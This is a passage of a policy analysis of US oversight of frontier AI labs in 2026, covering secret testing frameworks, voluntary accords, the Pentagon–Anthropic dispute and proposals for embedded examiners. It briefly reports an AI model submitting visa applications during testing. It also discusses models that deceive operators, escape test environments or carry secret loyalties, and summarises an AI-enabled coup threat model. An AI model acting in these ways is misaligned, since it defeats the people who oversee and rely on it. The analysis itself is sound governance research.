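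Liu would remedy this by having federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres do long-term technical work for the government and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Restrictions on outside work keep them from depending on AI labs for money. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a water company, for example, could tell whether it qualified.

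This would help with technical errors but would do less to address shared interests. The Defense Department would choose the centres, many of which depend on it for funding, and the NSA is part of that department. The experiment in Gujarat suggests it matters who chooses and pays the checker. A centre may hesitate to report that the NSA's threshold is too high if both answer to the same officials. If another department or Congress chose the assessors, they would be more independent of the Defense Department. Publishing the criteria for partners seems useful in any case, and would reveal no secrets about hacking.

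### A framework that outsiders can't read

The order required agencies to design the voluntary framework within 60 days. They finished by the 1 August deadline and briefed leading companies on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House has not published the framework.

Outsiders know about the framework mainly from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either term. Various officials, rather than a single agency, review each model. Labs are to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail and limits what the company's own employees can do with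 the model.

Testing a nearly finished model is sensible because it shows what the public will get. The limits on employees are sensible too, because they would cover some internal use, which many proposals for AI rules overlook. But these limits come after staff may have used the model for months, when the lab already has a launch date and customers waiting. A finding that required retraining would be far more expensive to act on then than halfway through development.

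The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The omission is strange from a safety point of view, because a company can withdraw a closed model but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A voluntary scheme would probably do little about Chinese open-weight models, but it could have covered American ones.

People who agree on little else about AI have criticised the secrecy. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argues for the libertarian Cato Institute that evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a lab's claims, which they can't do if nobody knows who the evaluators are or what they looked for. Londoño accepts that officials must hide details that would help attackers, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. In a letter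 of 9 September, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups urged Trump to release the framework. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reports that it was still secret in October, when two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it.

Secrecy on this scale damages adversarial distance in a way that secret test questions don't. Researchers who can read the criteria can argue that they are too weak, even without seeing the results. If the criteria and results are both secret, only the government and a few large companies can object, and neither has much reason to. Smaller labs may also have to decide whether to join a scheme that their largest competitors have read and they haven't, while customers start to prefer government-approved models.

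### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord on AI safety at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether these work, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

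Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more cautious and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same event.

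External auditors could visit a lab throughout the year and examine how it trains and uses models internally, which neither CAISI nor the NSA does. A board committee could then act on their findings without waiting for officials. But the companies hire the auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. AI auditors may have higher professional standards than those in Gujarat, but they will have similar reasons to please the client.

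### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. They must both keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests, a double mandate like the one that discredited the AEC.

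The task force has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but it began by telling AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour. It was responding to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrections, but they didn't explain how they would respond.

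On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, and that Michael will build a system for labs to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

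A reporting system would fill a serious gap, as OpenAI's late notice to the Australian government showed. But Michael's department buys AI from the labs, so if it receives the reports first, it may want to keep quiet about a flaw in a model that the armed forces rely on. Sending each report to CAISI and a civilian regulator at the same time would reduce this risk and take almost no extra work.

Ferguson's place on the task force may give the accord some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a lab that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it. But its chairman would have to be willing to bring the case against a company whose chief executive had signed the promise alongside the president.

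### The deadlines of 3 December

On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines for the accord's promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, announce a timetable for technical safety controls and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

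These dates are an improvement on the August framework because they give outsiders more to check. On 1 January, anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor. But the accord is still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and the audits themselves have no deadline. A company could hire an auditor in December and still have no findings a year later.

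The companies also write the standards. Auditors will arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, and will then assess each company against its own standards. Khlaaf and West's objection to Google DeepMind's safety cases also applies here. A strict auditor can report that a company broke a weak rule, but nothing in the published commitments lets the auditor replace the rule.

### The case for cooperation

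The best argument for the administration's approach is speed. Hacking abilities that alarmed officials in April led to an order in June and a testing framework in August. Congress would very probably have taken longer, and a law written in April might have had the wrong definitions by autumn, as California's did. NIST similarly says the CAISI agreements leave room to respond quickly as AI advances.

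Labs also say they want expert testers. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asks for a stronger CAISI (examined in Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A lab benefits when a competent government office finds a flaw before attackers do, particularly if the office can't punish the lab for it. Labs are also likely to be more open with testers who can't fine them.

The remaining argument is that waiting for reviews delays a lab's releases, so the United States may lose ground to China if Chinese labs don't have to wait. Agencies would also need enough staff to review more than one model at a time. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

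These reasons support starting with voluntary agreements more than they support stopping there. If Sacks is right that labs can give 30 days' access without delaying a release, a law requiring the same access wouldn't delay releases either. Opponents can reply that a compulsory review would grow longer over time, and they may be right, but Congress could write a limit into the statute, whereas nobody outside the White House can set one in a framework that officials may change in secret. The need for speed doesn't explain the secrecy either, since publishing a list of definitions takes very little time.

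### Does the scheme already work like licensing?

Some critics think the argument over voluntary testing is already out of date. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the administration now decides which standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them. Adam Thierer, who opposes most AI regulation, also speaks of a "de facto licensing regime". ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, which supports stricter rules, reaches a similar conclusion.

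Their evidence comes from two releases in June. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. It was offline three days later, after the Commerce Department sent a private letter restricting foreign access under export control law. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the apparent triggers were a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and concern about a jailbreak. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

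On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned an open launch but said officials had requested the change, which Sam Altman called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

The government used export controls to take one model offline and a request to delay another. Neither case went through the testing framework, which didn't exist until August. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI agreed to the request because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, since the cases were two weeks apart, though OpenAI may have agreed anyway. Public reporting since August has not identified any release that the framework delayed or changed. Because the framework and its results are unpublished, outsiders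 can't tell whether labs altered models during secret reviews or the reviews made no difference.

A comparison with an ordinary licence shows where the critics are right.

| Feature of an ordinary licence | US arrangement in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The company has to apply | No, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't authorise such a duty |
| Officials apply a published standard | No, the benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished |
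| The company must wait for approval | Not by law, but OpenAI waited with GPT-5.6 |
| Releasing without approval brings a penalty | None in the order, but officials can use export controls |
| The company gets reasons and can appeal | The order provides for neither |

The largest labs probably treat the government's approval as necessary, at least when officials show an interest in a model. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of that pressure, but it is too generous to the scheme as a whole. A licence protects the public by keeping untested products off the market, and it protects companies by telling them what they have to do. The US arrangement does neither reliably, because a lab can legally release a model that no official has seen, and can receive a private letter even if it follows every published rule.

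The June cases also complicate the fusion critique, since officials said no to two companies that the government worked with. But the public can't tell whether the officials had good reasons. It doesn't know what they learned about GPT-5.6 in those 12 days or whether OpenAI changed anything. There is also no published standard for judging whether the approval was lenient.

The restriction on Fable 5 also gives limited support to the precondition argument. It was the government's most forceful action against a frontier lab over a model's release, and it relied on a general power over exports that required no partnership with Anthropic. The warning behind it apparently came at least partly from another company's chief executive, although CAISI had a testing agreement with Anthropic at the time. A phone call seems to have helped take the model offline in June, after another had stopped a mild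 safety order in May.

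## When the overseer is also the customer or the owner

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, the Pentagon was already removing Anthropic's models from its networks as a threat to national security. Yet the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was still using one of them. The same government was therefore Anthropic's regulator, customer and opponent in court. Purchasing and ownership threaten adversarial distance more than testing or warnings do, because they give officials a direct interest in what a lab's models will do and how much the lab earns.

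### The uses that Anthropic refused

The conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic is unusually well documented because the lawsuits made emails and internal memos public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

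In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to cover. Anthropic is well placed to make the technical judgement that its product isn't reliable enough, but a company has no special authority to make the political judgement that the law is inadequate.

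Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If the company refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

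### The designation and the two lawsuits

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying it, wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

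Agencies with no part in the dispute obeyed the president within days. On 28 February, the NRC refused a request to use Claude. The NNSA, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, sent the company stop-work orders. It isn't clear whether the orders affected the classifier, but they show how a dispute over a military contract can spread to an agency that works with the same lab on safety. Dividing duties among agencies protects less than it seems to if one president can direct them all.

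Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached different results.

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
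| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech and denied it a hearing beforehand. She noted that the Pentagon had praised Claude for two years under the same restrictions. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

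The appeals court in Washington read the 2018 law more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions of Claude forever, and that Anthropic could train a future version to refuse tasks the Pentagon considers lawful. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

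CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism on behalf of the technology industry, which wants to keep control of its contract terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

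For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but it can't forbid those contractors from dealing with Anthropic on anything else. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the military had nearly finished replacing Claude on its classified networks.

### The NSA's exception and the June memorandum

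Anthropic announced Mythos in April, a month after the designation, and the government soon wanted it. By May, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* reports that the government and Anthropic were finalising a classified contract that left out the words "any lawful use" and kept the model away from Americans' data. White House officials wanted other companies to sign similar contracts. The spy agencies could easily accept these terms because the law already restricts their surveillance of Americans.

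The NSA's exception weakens the Pentagon's case, because it would be strange to exempt the NSA if Anthropic might really sabotage its own models. A less suspicious explanation is that officials thought the risk worth taking for hacking tools but not for weapons. But that would require judging each use separately, which the appeals court had excused the Pentagon from doing because it would be slow and costly.

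On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the memo directs agencies, including the FBI, to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies so that agency staff get new models sooner. The memo also directs Hegseth and the NSA's director to work with companies to protect models from theft and copying, and directs agencies to help secure data centres.

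The memorandum makes the lab's largest security customer one of its main protectors. A lab in Anthropic's position would get some of the help it needs against foreign spies from a department it is suing. There is no public evidence that officials have withheld protection over a contract dispute, but a lab might still hesitate to refuse a demand if it thought they could.

The memorandum forbids the use of AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Anthropic was worried about lawful surveillance. An agency might legally buy location records, browsing histories and photographs from data brokers and have a model combine them into a profile of every resident of a city. Analysts could do this for a few people, but a model could do it for millions.

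### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that the government, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military uses AI in lawful operations. AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. Two episodes gave the Pentagon some reason to worry. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. An Anthropic executive also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, apparently the one that captured Venezuela's president in January. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a commander would still not want to depend on a supplier's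 approval during an operation.

These are good reasons to buy from somebody else. Anthropic had offered to help with the transition, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. Just Security, a legal analysis site, argues that courts should largely defer to operational judgements about which tools to use, and it distinguishes these from legal sanctions that push third parties away from a company. On this view, the Pentagon was entitled to drop Claude but not to order its contractors to boycott Anthropic.

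Anthropic's case is weaker if contracts are supposed to provide lasting protection for the public. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions, and a future chief executive could give up the other two. The company also couldn't tell whether the Pentagon was respecting them. A promise that nobody outside the customer can check offers some protection, because a breach might leak and end up in court, but much less than inspection would.

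### Free to refuse, or punished for refusing?

The conflict supports both readings. Close ties didn't make Anthropic obedient. It refused, stayed in business and kept its two prohibitions. By May it was also finalising a contract with the NSA that would include a limit similar to one of them.

But refusing was expensive, and the contract was a small part of the cost. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, at least twenty times as much. More than 100 business customers asked the company what the designation meant for them. Most of the government's power over Anthropic therefore came from its influence on other buyers, and the California court removed much of that influence. A lab with less money or a less useful model might have given in before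 a judge ruled.

Other labs were watching, and in May the Pentagon's seven new AI suppliers accepted the "any lawful use" standard. They may have done so without pressure, since Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But a company that shared those concerns would have had a strong reason not to say so.

The government could punish a lab by means other than purchasing. A lab that refused all government business would still face the Defense Production Act threat and export controls like those on Fable 5. But purchasing gave the government a motive, because the Pentagon wanted particular uses of the model and Anthropic was blocking them.

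The dispute could also make labs less honest about safety. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for some tasks. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges at the appeal hearing in May suggested that AI's unpredictability, combined with the government's distrust of the company, could justify treating it as a risk. A lab's lawyers may conclude that telling a customer about a model's faults is dangerous. Michael is now also responsible for building the system that labs are meant to use to warn the government about such faults.

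### What a government stake would change

On the day he signed the memorandum, Trump confirmed that officials were discussing public stakes in AI companies and said that "pieces could be given to the American public". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares, and a fund could pay the returns to households. Nobody had settled the size of the stakes. Trump also said his economic views weren't far from those of Bernie Sanders, who had proposed the 50 percent stake. The Commerce Department had recently set a precedent in quantum computing by agreeing to give nine companies about $2 billion in exchange for shares.

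A government that owns a stake in a lab loses money when strict regulation lowers the lab's value. If delaying a model for three months lowered the lab's market value by $40 billion, a government with a 10 percent stake would lose $4 billion on paper. If the fund paid dividends to households, they would lose too, and some voters who might otherwise have supported the delay would have a reason to oppose it.

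Owning shares in a single AI lab gives the government a financial reason to favour that lab, which taxing corporate profits does not. The federal government takes 21 percent of profits from every company, so if a delay at OpenAI sends customers to Google, the Treasury can tax Google's extra profit instead. A government that owned shares only in OpenAI would lose money when the customers left. It could avoid favouring one lab by holding equal stakes in all of them, but it would still lose money from any rule that slowed the whole industry.

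Government ownership could also make a lab safer. Private investors may abandon a lab that spends a third of its budget on security or misses a launch, while a public owner could accept lower profits. Voting shares could give officials information and a say in decisions without a new law. However, the June proposals were about sharing wealth, and if the donated shares carried no votes, they would give the government a reason to be lenient but no control over safety.

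The damage also depends on who holds the shares. Shares held by an independent fund that can't instruct the regulator, and whose returns don't finance it, would do less harm than shares held by the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and enforces export controls. But the president would still have an interest in the fund doing well, and the agencies' quick obedience in February suggests that formal separation within the executive branch may not be enough.

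### The case for one national or allied project

Some people think the government should go further and bring the development of the most capable models into one project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to automate its own research within a few years and quickly become far more capable than people. A start-up could not protect such a system from Chinese spies, he argued, and a private chief executive should not command it. Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would therefore lead a project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps working with the labs much as it does with defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, and that the labs' researchers would move to secure sites. He also argued that a lead over China would give the project time to slow down if its safety work fell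 behind.

Aschenbrenner relies mainly on the existing constitutional order as a safeguard. He trusts its courts, legislature and military chain of command more than a company's board. He also wants a coalition of democracies to take part and to share the benefits widely.

The events of 2026 are a small test of this safeguard. Anthropic waited 27 days for a temporary court order and six months for a judgment, and the two courts still disagree. The appeals court explicitly gave the Pentagon more deference because the case involved national security, and it would probably do the same in any case about a secret AI project. Courts did restrain the executive, but slowly, and only because there was an independent company with the money and legal standing to sue, which there would not be under a single state project.

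*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises doubts about private labs similar to Aschenbrenner's but argues that the government would have to build safety into the project deliberately. The 2025 proposal for an allied partnership addresses the concentration of power more directly. Under it, the United States, its allies and companies would carry out the largest training runs together, and an international agency would check each country's domestic regulation. Countries without certified regulation couldn't import advanced chips. An ally could object more safely than any American agency to a misuse that Washington wanted to hide. But this works only if the allies have real access and can withdraw something the project needs, such as chips, money or computing sites.

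Philip Zelikow and colleagues make a more modest case in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a 2024 report for the Hoover Institution. They want the United States and its allies to find out for themselves the worst that an enemy could do with frontier AI, and to prepare defences together. That requires government experts with good access to models, but the government doesn't have to own the labs or merge them.

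### Public ownership alongside private labs

Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders support public ownership for a different reason. They worry that a few companies will design AI to serve their shareholders, so they propose "public AI", meaning models that public bodies build and run under democratic control. Their safeguards are openness about how the models work, broad access, and political accountability for the public bodies. Private companies could still build their own models, and the public ones would set a standard for them to match, like a public option in health care.

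Under this arrangement, a regulator still has private labs to regulate, and the government gains experts who have built a model themselves. They would depend less on a lab's explanations, and that dependence is a serious weakness of current oversight. The conflict of interest is also smaller than in a single project, although the government would have reasons to be hard on private labs, because it competes with them, and easy on the lab it owns.

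Public AI is less suited to frontier safety. A model that is open enough for citizens to examine can't also have its weights secured at SL5. If the public model is much weaker than the private ones, openness does little harm, but the model also does little to control the dangerous systems. If it is equally capable, its builders will face the same pressure for secrecy as other developers. Schneier and Sanders are mainly trying to make ordinary AI services accountable, and their proposal is more convincing for that purpose.

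### Whether several projects are safer than one

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought found it very unclear whether merging Western AGI projects into one would help. Their best guess was that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A merger would end the race between Western labs, but it might speed up the race with China by making the Western effort look more threatening. A single project could spend more on security and would have fewer sites to defend, but it would be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson therefore recommend measures that help whether there is one project or several.

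*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains more fully the reasons to fear concentrated power. Anyone who wants to seize a country illegally has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems can do this work, a small group may no longer need their cooperation.

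Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might spread unnoticed through the government and armed forces. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities such as planning, hacking and weapons design, which would give them an advantage nobody else could counter. They suggest training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful abilities.

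Their argument partly supports both sides of the Pentagon dispute. The Pentagon feared that a developer could secretly shape a model's behaviour, and a secret loyalty is the extreme version of that. A government that relies on one company's model is also exposed to that company. But the government can address these risks by testing each model and buying from several suppliers, without punishing a company that states its terms openly. Anthropic's refusal to support lethal autonomous warfare addressed the opposite danger, since replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons removes one of the oldest obstacles to a coup, which is that soldiers can refuse an unlawful order.

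Hadshar and Davidson think several labs and a separate state can check one another. The state can inspect a lab and prosecute its leaders, and a lab can refuse an unlawful demand, sue, or tell the public. If one lab's model has a hidden loyalty, competing models of similar strength can help detect and defend against it. A single state project would remove most of these checks, because the people who might object would all work for the same employer.

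| Arrangement | Who controls the most capable models | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's national project | One government, with contractors | Courts and legislature |
| Allied partnership | Several governments and companies | Allies that can object or withdraw |
| Schneier and Sanders's public AI | Public bodies and private labs | Voters, openness, competition |
| Several labs and a separate state | Private labs | The state and rival labs |

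Having several labs protects well against exclusive access but poorly against unlawful demands, because a government that wants help with something improper needs only one willing supplier. Suppose each lab has an 80 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The government would then find a partner 20 percent of the time with one lab and about 79 percent of the time with seven (1 − 0.8⁷). Competition makes this worse, because a lab that refuses loses the contract to a rival. When the Pentagon needed companies that would accept "any lawful use" in 2026, seven agreed.

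The labs that refuse can still help. They will have comparable models that legislators, courts or journalists could use to detect and resist an abuse, and by refusing they may warn the public that something is wrong. If Anthropic had quietly agreed, few people outside the government would have known that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of AI.

### The reply that nobody elected the labs

Hegseth said in February that the American people and their commander-in-chief would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious objection to relying on labs as a check. Voters can't remove Amodei or Altman, and investors can press either of them to give up a principle that costs money. A lab's leaders could also use their power for themselves, and *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about company executives as well as heads of state. If one lab were far ahead of the others,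 its refusal would almost amount to a veto over national policy.

A lab's refusal amounts to a veto only when the government has no alternative, and the Pentagon had several. Soldiers, doctors and civil servants are not elected either, but they can refuse to take part in things they consider wrong, and democracies generally regard this as a protection. The case for letting a lab refuse is much stronger than the case for letting it decide what others may do.

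Elections also do little to control decisions that voters never hear about. Congress could write limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, and voters could judge the people responsible. But the planned limit on how the NSA can use Anthropic's model on Americans' data would be part of a classified contract, and the two parties could remove it without telling anyone.

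## Where a line could be drawn

A limit in a classified contract lasts only as long as both parties want it. Longer-lasting limits would have to come from how a government organises its dealings with the labs. In older industries, overseers did worst when they wanted the company to succeed or when the company chose who judged it. Working close to the company did much less harm. This is a reason to separate some of the state's jobs rather than keep the whole state away from the labs.

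### Separate agencies for helping, buying and regulating

Under this arrangement, one agency protects labs from spies, another buys their models, and a third decides whether a model is safe enough to use or release. Each has its own budget and its own head, so no official has to weigh a useful contract against a bad test result. The agencies can still share information. The regulator needs to know if someone has stolen a model's weights, and the buyer needs to know if the model deceives its users.

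US proposals separate these jobs only partly. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Energy Department before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department employs the weapons scientists who helped Anthropic with its nuclear classifier. But it also plans to give its researchers access to Claude, so it would be testing the models of one of its own suppliers.

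In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would establish CAISI by law and rely on it instead, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. CAISI does not build weapons, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and has agreed to take shares in quantum computing companies.

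Separate departments also answer to the same president, and in February agencies with no part in the Pentagon's dispute dropped Claude within days. A regulator outside the executive branch might be better able to resist presidential pressure. In July the administration considered a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under government supervision (Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026)). The president would have less direct control over such a body, but the plan was to vet models "with industry input", and because there are so few frontier labs, that input could come from the companies under review.

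### Close ties for security, distance on releases

A government could work very closely with labs to protect model weights and still keep the agencies that provide the protection out of decisions about releases. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the think tank IAPS, suggests that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier labs and data centres and offer them voluntary help with detecting threats. The NSA could do this without judging whether a model should be released.

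A line is difficult to draw because security agencies have information relevant to the judgement. An aide to Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested dividing the testing by subject. National security experts could test whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside groups test whether it deceives its operators or escapes from a test environment (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

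This is a sensible division of testing, but somebody still has to make the decision. The line holds best if a security agency can give evidence about a model but has no vote on the outcome. The agency would send the regulator a written finding that states its degree of confidence, and the regulator would have to reply in writing. Executive Order 14409 does the opposite by letting the NSA's director decide which models count as covered frontier models and only consult everybody else.

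### Examiners who work at the lab but answer to someone else

The fullest recent proposal for embedded examiners is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026). A team of federal examiners would work inside each company that develops the most advanced models, with full access to its facilities and models. The examiners would review safeguards while the company was still building them, and would check them against a public hazard scale modelled on the categories the government uses for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would have six months to publish the scale.

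Examiners of this kind would close the largest gap in current oversight, because they could see a model months before its launch. Limiting them to national security, as the November framework does, and giving them no say over content or business decisions would make it harder for officials to use them to influence what chatbots tell people. But the limit would cause arguments, because a lab could call its launch date a business decision when an examiner objected to it on national security grounds.

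The framework leaves open who would employ the examiners, how long they would stay and whether they could stop anything. One of its models is the Defense Contract Management Agency, whose staff work inside weapons factories. That agency represents a buyer, so its inspectors check that the customer gets what it paid for. The framework also cites the examiners at banks and nuclear plants, who are a better model because they work for a regulator.

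The evidence from other industries favours fixed terms, decisions made off site, and pay that the lab can't influence. If five labs each had six examiners on three-year terms, the government would need 30 examiners. Replacing two at each lab every year would leave four with at least a year's experience there, which is about how long nuclear inspectors said they needed to learn a plant. If each examiner cost $500,000 a year, a levy of $3 million per lab would pay for the whole scheme, so money is not the main obstacle. Finding ten suitable people a year may be harder, because the labs would also want to hire them.

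### Verifiers the lab neither chooses nor pays

Private verifiers could do some of this work. In July, the draft by Obernolte and Trahan became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting, 2026). *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the June draft, describes how verification would work. CAISI would decide what risk was acceptable, with advice from the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. Verifiers licensed by CAISI would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year.

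This avoids a weakness of the September accord, under which auditors will assess labs against standards the labs wrote themselves. It also meets one demand that ARI (2026) and 19 other groups made in a September letter to Senate leaders, that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards.

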